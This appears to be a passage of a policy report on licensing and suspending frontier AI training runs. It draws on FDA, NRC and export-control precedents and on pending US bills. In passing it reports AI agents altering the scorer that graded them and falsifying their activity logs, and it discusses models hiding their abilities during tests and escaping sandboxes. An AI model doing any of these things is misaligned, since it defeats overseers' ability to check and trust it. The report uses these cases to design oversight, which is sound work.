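Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. It can cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. In Finland in 1975, 17 patients developed the condition within six months of the drug's introduction, and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*).

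When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it allowed the drug to be dispensed only to patients who had weekly blood tests. The company could not put off the tests for years, as it could a confirmatory trial, because it lost sales when patients went untested. The FDA relaxed the schedule as evidence accumulated. From 1998, patients could switch to a test every two weeks after six months of treatment, and from 2005, to one every four weeks after a year.

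The system broke down in 2015, when the FDA combined six registries into one REMS. Data went missing, doctors and pharmacists waited a long time on the phone, and some patients couldn't get their medicine. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52 percent of patients would be refused clozapine if the system required a current test result. Some of these patients had probably been tested, but their doctors had not entered the result.

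From 2015 to 2024, the FDA chose not to enforce the check that clozapine patients had a current blood test, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its advisers. From November 2021, it also did not enforce the other main checks, such as whether the patient was enrolled. About 65 percent of outpatients still took part in the program.

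Testing continued, but less often than the label recommended. Two studies of insurance claims found medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month in the first six months of treatment, when patients should have had about four. The FDA's studies found very few deaths. But the REMS had never fully operated, so neither the agency nor the manufacturers could say how much it had reduced the risk.

The harm to patients was easier to see. Until 2015, the minimum blood counts required for clozapine kept many Black patients off the drug because their counts are naturally and harmlessly lower. The FDA estimated that roughly 814,000 to 1.2 million Americans have schizophrenia that resists other treatment, yet fewer than 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. Blood tests and paperwork explain only part of this gap, since the drug can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and severe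 constipation.

The briefing originally said that full enforcement could have delayed or withheld treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. The FDA (2024) replaced this claim with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. The corrected figure shows how much the program depended on exceptions, but not how many patients would have gone without the drug.

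Psychiatric News (2024) reported that the advisers voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 against requiring doctors to document the tests and pharmacies to verify them. The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the REMS in February 2025 and formally ended it on June 13. The FDA (2025) still recommends the same tests, but pharmacies no longer have to check that they were done.

Preusch and colleagues followed prescribing in a large database of medical records through April 2026. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from an average of 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients a month, and the share of schizophrenia patients on clozapine rose from 6 to 7 percent. The increase was gradual, and the study can't show that ending the REMS caused it. The number of new clozapine patients fell slightly, from 154 to 140 a month, but the rate rose because the database covered fewer patients.

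*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a national survey, found that two-thirds of doctors who prescribed clozapine agreed that the program's advantages outweighed its drawbacks. The survey would have missed doctors whom the paperwork had deterred from prescribing clozapine.

### Train now, prove later

An AI license could work like accelerated approval. Suppose a regulator allows an RL run on the condition that the developer later completes a study of whether the model hides its abilities during tests. The study is due six months after the run and costs $50 million in staff time and computation. Meanwhile the developer can use the model internally, sell it and start training the next one.

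This developer would have the same incentives as Makena's owners. Until it gets permission, delay costs it money, so it wants to produce the evidence quickly. After that, it has a reason to delay, because the study might produce a bad result. If the only sanction were an FDA-style fine capped at $10 million, the developer would save $40 million by never doing the study. The regulator could threaten to withdraw permission, but by then customers would depend on the model and the training run would be over.

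Six months is also long enough that a developer starting a new run every five months would begin the next one before the study was due. If the study were delayed by 64 months, as Makena's was, the developer would start about a dozen more runs during the delay.

The regulator could change the incentive without taking away a product, by withholding permission for the next training run until the developer finishes overdue work from the last one. Drug law has no such rule, so a company with a late confirmatory trial can still win approval for a different drug. For an AI developer that loses $17.8 million for each day of delay, as in the earlier examples, a three-day wait would cost more than the study.

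The FDA's records suggest several ways in which such a rule could fail:

- The due date could fall too late. A developer will negotiate for a long schedule, so the license should make the study due before the next run starts, whenever that is.
- The developer could file a poor study. The FDA counts a study as on schedule once the company submits the final report, even if the agency hasn't accepted it. An AI regulator could let pretraining begin when the developer files the study, but hold back RL until it has accepted the results.
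- The developer could argue that the old model is obsolete and ask for a release. This will often be true. In fiscal 2024 the FDA released companies from 81 requirements and replaced only 19 of them with revised ones. An AI regulator should normally transfer the question to the new model.
- The obligation could get lost in a sale or reorganization. It should therefore apply to any company that acquires the model or the team that trained it.

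A license could also borrow FDORA's requirement that the trial be under way. Before starting a run, the developer would have to sign contracts with outside evaluators, give them access, and run the planned tests on its current model as a baseline. Some evidence, such as how a model behaves over a year of ordinary use, can only be gathered later, and for this the best a regulator can do is impose a well-designed duty to follow up. But a developer can provide evidence about containment before the run, so there is little reason to accept a promise to provide it afterward.

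The clozapine REMS is a possible model for enforcing a condition every day. The software that assigns jobs to a cluster could block any RL job unless the sandbox had passed an escape test within the past seven days. The test system should record the result automatically, because a check that relies on manual data entry will also block people who ran the test but forgot the form. A small allowance for errors would also help. The 2021 version of the REMS let an outpatient pharmacy dispense the drug despite an overdue form up to three times a year for each patient, if it had a recent test result.

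The FDA had a strong reason to waive its rule, since patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can relapse into psychosis. Halting a training run does not usually hurt anyone this way, though it delays whatever good the model would have done. An AI regulator would therefore have less reason to make exceptions for nine years, but it would face more pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

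### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug stays the same after approval, so the trial that failed in 2019 tested the same compound the FDA had approved in 2011. A developer, however, can retrain a model every few weeks, and a good result for one version may not hold for the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Evidence that arrives a year late may be about a system nobody uses anymore, which is another reason to require evidence before each training run.

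A drug is also easier to withdraw than an AI model. When the FDA withdraws an approval, production stops and the remaining supply runs out or expires, whereas a model's weights don't expire and anyone who has a copy can make more. An AI developer can also use an unproven model to build its successor faster, which a drug company can't do with an unproven pill. And an ineffective drug harms patients one at a time, while a model that escaped during training could do most of its damage before any follow-up study was due.

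Drug regulators have a large advantage because they know how to run a trial that will answer their question. A trial of 1,700 women was enough to settle whether Makena worked. Nobody can yet design an equally decisive study of whether a model is deceptive, so a regulator that didn't intend to ban further training would have to limit the rule to studies with a known method and a clear end point, such as a fixed number of escape tests or a comparison of a model's scores in training and in evaluation.

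## Suspending and revoking a license

Suspending a license for AI training is of little use unless the training run stops while the developer contests the suspension. The drug Avastin kept its breast cancer approval for two years after Genentech submitted disappointing trial results, and Makena kept its approval for four years after similar results. A 90-day training run would finish long before a dispute of either length was resolved.

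The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most US federal agencies, normally requires an agency to tell a license holder in writing what it did wrong and give it a chance to comply before suspending or revoking the license. The agency can skip this step if the breach was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The holder can usually get a hearing within the agency and then appeal to a court.

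Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC can make a suspension order effective immediately, so the reactor stays shut while the operator waits for a hearing. Before the hearing, the operator can ask for a ruling that the order was based on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error rather than adequate evidence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, grounds for revocation include false statements in the application, failure to run the plant as the license requires, and any fact that would have justified refusing the license. For AI, that last ground could cover the discovery that a model had hidden its abilities during tests.

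At a hearing, the agency generally has the burden of proof, whereas in an affirmative safety demonstration the developer has it. Once a developer has permission to start RL, a regulator that wants to withdraw that permission has to justify doing so.

A regulator could keep the burden on the developer by granting permission one stage at a time and requiring a new request at each hold point. Congress would have to make this explicit in the statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency considers a timely renewal application, so a developer might otherwise apply at the last minute and continue training.

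### What the developer would lose

A suspended run can resume from its latest checkpoint, so the illustrative developer would lose hardly any finished work. At $17.8 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost it $801 million, but its staff could spend the time fixing the fault and testing the model. If the suspension lasted many months, researchers would start to leave and the chips would lose much of their value.

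How much a developer loses when its license is revoked depends on what the license covers. If it covers one run, the developer loses the computation already done on that run and can apply again. If it covers the company, the developer also has a training cluster and a research staff that it can't lawfully use for their main purpose. The $4 billion cluster from the earlier example would still be worth perhaps $2 billion halfway through its four-year life.

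However, chips are easier to reuse than a reactor. The company could run older models on them or rent them to a licensed competitor, and its researchers could find new jobs within weeks. Much of the loss would therefore fall on shareholders, while the work moved to other companies that might be no safer. The company would still have its checkpoints, so a revocation order would have to specify who keeps them and whether anyone may train them further.

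### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. About a week earlier, the agency had received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. Its investigators found that control room staff, including supervisors, had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months. The order took effect immediately, when one of the plant's two reactors was running and the other was already down for refueling.

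No equipment had failed and no accident had occurred. The NRC didn't need to calculate the chance of a meltdown, because the plant was required to have alert operators and witnesses could say that it didn't. Managers had let the problem continue for months, so a promise to do better would have been worth little. The reactor that had been running did not restart until late 1989, after the company had replaced its top executives and satisfied the NRC. The agency also fined the company $1.25 million, but the suspension was by far the heavier penalty. At the illustrative reactor's cost of $1.06 million a day, more than two and a half years offline would come to about $1 billion.

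At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the NRC's evidence was a forecast rather than witness accounts. In early 2001, workers at another plant found cracks in metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could blow it out and coolant would escape. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled in the spring. In November, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut the plant down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy offered to shut it down on February 16 instead, and the NRC accepted.

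Workers then found cracked nozzles, and in March 2002 they unexpectedly found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had corroded through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding the coolant in.

That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed these findings. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so staff had used guidance written for license changes. FirstEnergy had made matters worse by giving the NRC inaccurate information about earlier inspections, and the agency fined it $5.45 million for this in 2005. The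 plant stayed shut for two years, far longer than the seven weeks FirstEnergy had gained.

Davis-Besse's license already prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, so a confirmed leak would have forced a shutdown without an order. But nobody could confirm a leak at the nozzles without shutting down the reactor to inspect them. A regulator would be in the same position if it had to halt a training run to find out whether the model had a hidden problem. The specimen clause for RL avoids this by requiring the run to stop when a test result is missing.

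The two cases involved different officials, 14 years apart, so they can't prove much, but they suggest that a regulator will find it easier to stop a training run over a broken rule than over a predicted disaster. The developer can dispute a prediction, and can always propose stopping at a later date that sounds reasonable.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has forced a frontier model offline once, though not through a license for AI development. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company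 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The letter imposed what export law calls an "is informed" requirement, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the text, which Bloomberg had published on June 16. Commerce cited two authorities:

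- 15 CFR 744.22, which covers exports for military intelligence use by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China;
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The essay found both a poor fit. The letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable customers receive answers without seeing the weights or code. The government could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on large numbers of those answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal authority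 plausible but the facts unclear.

Those facts are still in dispute. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that officials had told it only verbally about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The technique involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company had brushed off the government's initial concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company denied this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks and had not needed other agencies to review it (S&P Global, 2026).

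Two weeks after the order, Commerce let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but he did not say what had changed in the model.

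Neither the order nor Anthropic's two statements mention training, and there is no public evidence that a training run stopped. The order probably slowed some research, because foreign employees could not use the two models for about two weeks. A future order could affect training much more. The Harvard essay notes that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal basis for restricting foreign engineers who work on a training run than for restricting foreign customers, and a developer that relies on such engineers might have to stop the run.

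The June order took effect as fast as the Peach Bottom order, but Anthropic had not broken any published rule and had no stated condition to meet before it could restart.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would create a written procedure for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve new help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

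The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Given what happened at Davis-Besse, officials may not choose the broader reading when a company stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

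The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on a developer that fights it for as long as the bill allows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect and training stops |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
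| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

A final order requires written findings with supporting facts and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. Without a renewal, the whole process could cost the illustrative developer up to $2.4 billion.

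At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard close to the NRC's test for an urgent shutdown. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which may overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not automatically lift the order, so the run would normally stay stopped while the case is pending.

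Instead of ordering a complete halt, the Secretary may restrict particular uses or tie the restriction to missing safeguards. For example, an order could forbid RL with software tools until a sandbox had passed an escape test, while letting the developer continue pretraining. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must rule within 14 days on a request to lift it. If the Secretary had issued such an order in June, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

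The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, which by itself is less than the $17.8 million the illustrative developer would lose by obeying. But anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The attorney general could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm. These provisions would probably deter executives much more than the fine.

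The Secretary could issue an emergency order only by showing an imminent catastrophe, even if a developer had skipped every test in its own framework. The FRONTIER Act has no lesser suspension for a developer that breaks its promises. The Secretary would therefore have to show danger, the problem the NRC faced at Davis-Besse, and could not rely on misconduct, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

### Whether an order could reach a smaller run

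The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations over 90 days, at a steady rate, would pass that threshold on day 45. If the model showed alarming behavior on day 30, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed yet, so the Secretary had no power to issue an order.

The Secretary could reasonably answer that a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which would make little sense if a model qualified only after crossing the line. The power also covers "development," which naturally includes the work that leads to a finished model. But courts tend to read unclear laws narrowly when a violation can lead to prison, and the past tense in the definition favors the developer.

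The text has a second gap. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce." A half-trained model that nobody has used might also fall outside this definition, whatever its size. Courts usually interpret interstate commerce broadly, so this argument is probably weaker than the first.

The first gap would close quickly for the largest runs. A run of 10^27 operations over 90 days would cross the threshold on day nine. The bill would cover RL on a finished frontier model from the first step, because it also counts the original training. It also extends an order to any model the developer makes by modifying the named model, or by later training a new model largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by renaming the model.

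A developer might still get around the order by going back to an early checkpoint, though. If the Secretary named only the current model, the developer could argue that a checkpoint from day 30 was not made by modifying it. An order should therefore name the run and all its checkpoints. The bill would still not cover small, specialized models, since it lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

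Congress could fix most of this by adding one sentence to cover any model in training that the developer plans to take past the threshold. As of December 1, it was unclear whether a revised bill would do so. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. They mention no change to the emergency power. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the July bill was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

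### A judge's order or a general pause

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, the AEGIS Act, which Politico first reported on October 16. It uses the same thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Even after finding an imminent risk, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to order the suspension, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

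An administration would find it harder to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary. Federal judges can issue a temporary order within about a day in an emergency, so requiring a court order need not cause much delay if the evidence is clear. With evidence like the NRC's at Davis-Besse, however, a judge would hear confident experts on both sides, and training would continue until the judge ruled.

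It is unclear whether the draft would let a judge halt training. CNA describes the power as blocking a model's "release or use," but the draft would forbid every other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development. If a judge could not suspend it either, the act would leave the federal government with less power over a dangerous training run than it has now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

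Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it. The disagreement has also affected a Senate bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing. Punchbowl reported that disputes with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold, and that the company objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

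According to a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The act would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and the agency would supervise their destruction. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty," and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

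Under this plan, nobody has to prove that a particular run is dangerous, which avoids the difficulty the NRC had at Davis-Besse. But the pause would also stop harmless work, and its length would depend on how fast the government built the agency. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one that favored AI could open the agency quickly and approve everything.

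| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the work | Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | A judge, at Commerce's request | Congress, for everyone |
| What they must show | No published standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from a listed cause | Nothing about a particular model |
| How the halt ends | Commerce relents | Expiry, or the developer meets the stated conditions | By order of the court | The new agency is ready |
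| Effect on training | Indirect, through foreign staff | Can halt it, with doubts below 10^26 operations | Unclear | Halts advanced development |

### Arbitrary orders and the Constitution

An official who can stop a training run can also use that power to punish a company. The June order came months after a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

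This history doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, and Kessler gave another explanation. But Commerce acted in private and published no standard, so outsiders have no good way to check. Duncan (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked on June 18 whether other companies should expect the same treatment. Export law offers companies little protection here because it exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the ordinary right to challenge an agency's reasoning in court.

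The FRONTIER Act would be an improvement, but it would give the power to the cabinet post whose holder signed the June letter, and the Secretary would choose who conducts the hearing. The bill would make section 8 the only way for the government to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and companies could sue over any other order issued on that ground. An administration could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, cited military intelligence use.

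A provisional order could be the easiest to abuse because courts generally could not review it until the Secretary had issued a final order. If the Secretary let it lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get ordinary review of a decision that had cost it $801 million. The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, though courts are reluctant to read a law as closing off constitutional claims.

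Due process does not necessarily require a hearing before a suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him first, but that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterward. Under Section 8, a hearing decision could take up to 40 days, which is fast for an agency but nearly half the length of a 90-day training run. A developer could reasonably argue that this is too slow, especially if it had received no notice.

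Developers would raise other constitutional objections. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon relied on free speech and due process, and argued that the government had unconstitutionally singled out one company for punishment (Raul 2026, *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*). A license condition that applied the same published test to every large run would be much easier to defend than a secret letter to one company. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week, while training stayed stopped. This would combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the independence of Anthropic's draft.

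### Whether anyone would revoke a license

Revocation may be too severe to be a believable threat. Suppose losing its license would cost a developer $200 billion, and skipping a four-day hold point would save it $71 million. If the developer expected revocation even once in every 2,800 breaches, it would comply. But a government that depended on the company's models, feared helping China or worried about the stock market might never revoke the license over a missed test, and if developers knew this, the penalty would not deter them.

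The June order is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, since the government took a leading company's best models offline overnight. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models. But the halt lasted less than three weeks, and the company's older models kept working. Permanently closing a developer would be a much bigger step. The threat also gives companies little guidance on how to avoid a penalty, because nobody has published the rules they would have to follow.

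Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government needs proportionate remedies instead of blunt emergency tools. For a training license, the regulator could write a series of steps in advance:

1. If a test is late or a failed monitor is still broken at its deadline, the run stops until the developer has fixed the problem.
2. If the developer trained when it should have stopped, it must suspend all frontier training for three times as long as the breach lasted.
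3. If it concealed a result or lied about one, all its frontier training stops until outside inspectors have checked every current run.
4. If it defies a suspension or lies again, the regulator revokes its license.

Like a nuclear repair deadline, the first two steps would apply without an official having to decide whether the breach was serious enough. Under the second step, a developer that gained four days by skipping a hold point would lose 12 if the regulator caught it, so it would expect to lose more time than it gained once the chance of detection exceeded one in three. If detection were less likely, the suspension would have to be longer.

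Automatic steps can be triggered by mistake. The clozapine registry would have blocked thousands of patients from getting the drug because of missing data, and the FDA stopped enforcing it. The triggers should be facts that are quick to establish, such as whether a test happened on time, and a developer should be able to restart within hours if the regulator's records are wrong. Deciding whether a model is deceptive or an executive lied would still require a hearing, but the regulator could suspend training first and hold the hearing within days, as in *Barry v. Barchi*.

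A company might also budget for the lower steps. If it could afford a 12-day suspension once a year, it might keep breaching its license, and the regulator might keep repeating the second step rather than move to the fourth. Repeated breaches should therefore lead automatically to longer suspensions.

The threat of revocation would be more believable if revocation did less damage. When a US bank fails, regulators usually transfer its deposits to another bank over a weekend, so customers hardly notice. An AI regulator could similarly appoint a trustee to keep approved models running for customers, secure the checkpoints, and sell or rent the hardware to licensed developers. Shareholders would lose heavily, but hospitals and businesses would keep their software. But the buyers would probably be the few remaining frontier companies, which would make each of them even harder to close.

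The graduated system would be weakest against a developer that expected its current run to put it permanently ahead of everyone else. A suspension after the run would come too late to remove that advantage. To deter such a developer, the regulator would need the power to stop a run in progress, and executives would have to believe they could go to prison for continuing.

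## How a regulator would learn that a run had breached its license

A regulator with the power to halt a run in progress has to discover the breach before the run ends. The evidence it needs depends on the license condition, and breaches of some conditions leave better records than others.

| Condition | Records that would show a breach | What someone has to do on site |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | Logs of every job on the cluster; chip counts; electricity use | Count the chips now and then |
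| Checkpoint tests | Dated results, each tied to a particular checkpoint | Run the test or watch it |
| No internet or forbidden tools during RL | Network logs; lists of tasks and tools | Try to get out of the sandbox; ask staff about odd traffic |
| Security of the cluster | Logs of entry, access and changed settings | Test the locks, the guards and the isolation |
| Limits on internal use | Logs of which accounts used the model, and for what | Ask employees how they use it |

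Computation is the easiest of these to check from a distance. Internal use is probably the hardest, because a log can show that an engineer asked the model for code but not whether the code helped build the next model.

A regulator also can't rely on records that the model can alter. In July, OpenAI's agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A license should therefore require logs from equipment that the model can't write to, with copies sent directly to the regulator. For checkpoint tests, the developer can supply a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the checkpoint file, so that the regulator can confirm that the evaluator tested the same checkpoint the developer continued training.

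Someone also has to understand what the records mean. OpenAI took about two months to understand the unauthorized traffic from May. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. For the May traffic, that period might have started in July. An on-site inspector could have asked about the traffic in May, but might not have understood it either.

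### Adding up the computation

Before any of this, the regulator has to know whether the license covers the run. Suppose it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and on average they run at 40 percent of that speed. In a day the cluster performs

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^23 operations

Pretraining takes 90 days and uses 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The developer then spends 40 days on RL with the same cluster. This adds 3.5 × 10^25 and brings the total to 1.12 × 10^26.

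If the rule counts only pretraining, or counts each stage separately, the license never applies. If it adds the stages together as they happen, the license applies from the 26th day of RL. If it counts the planned total, the license applies from the first day of pretraining.

The FRONTIER Act adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other substantial modification. If a license used the same rule, the developer could spend 25 days training this model to use software tools before any condition on RL applied. Counting the planned total instead would avoid this delay, but the developer would have to file its plan in advance and amend it before extending the run.

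The rule also has to define what counts as RL computation, because RL uses computation both to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to update its weights. If generating attempts took three-quarters of the RL computation and the rule counted only the updates, the total would be 8.6 × 10^25, and the license would never apply. The bill's wording most naturally includes both, but a regulation should make that explicit.

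An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days would have to guess what percentage of full speed the chips had averaged. The 130-day run would total 9.8 × 10^25 operations at 35 percent and 1.26 × 10^26 at 45 percent. A regulator could detect a run at three times the limit this way, but would need the job logs to settle a case this close.

The regulator can check the pretraining logs against a common rule of thumb, which estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 13 trillion fragments would need 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the example. However, developers guard these figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

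### Inspectors who work at the plant

Suppose the license forbids internet access during RL. On day 12 of a run, an engineer changes a network setting, and the sandbox gains a route to the internet. How soon the run stops depends on who is monitoring it and what they can do when they find a breach.

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two at each site. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the operator must give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have, as long as the inspectors follow the security and radiation rules. Employees may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector might start the day by reading the control room logs and the latest problems workers have reported, then go and watch a test.

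An inspector who finds a diesel generator out of service tells the shift manager. Resident inspectors can't order a shutdown, but they rarely need to, because the repair deadline in the technical specifications applies anyway. If the operator disputes the finding, the inspector takes it to the NRC's regional office, and senior officials can issue an order.

An AI inspector with the same access could find the changed setting in the log on the morning of day 13 and tell the run's manager. If the license already required a halt, the developer would have to stop the run without waiting for an order. If the manager refused, the agency could order a halt that took effect immediately.

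Resident inspectors can check only a sample of what happens. Two inspectors working 40 hours each without overlapping would cover 80 of the 168 hours in a week. The inspectors at Davis-Besse did not discover the corroded reactor lid. Inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so the NRC generally moves them to another site after seven years at most.

### What the embedded evaluators may see

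Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check an AI company's work from the authority to stop it. They argue that outside evaluators have only the first. A bank supervisor, by comparison, doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can move from a question to a warning to an order. As a last resort, the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. (Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject.)

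In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

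OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table gives the published terms for the other three. METR's terms come from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

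| Evaluator | Size or length | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Code, data, RL results and checkpoints | Agreed claims and models; only employees OpenAI has authorized |
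| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on any further access |

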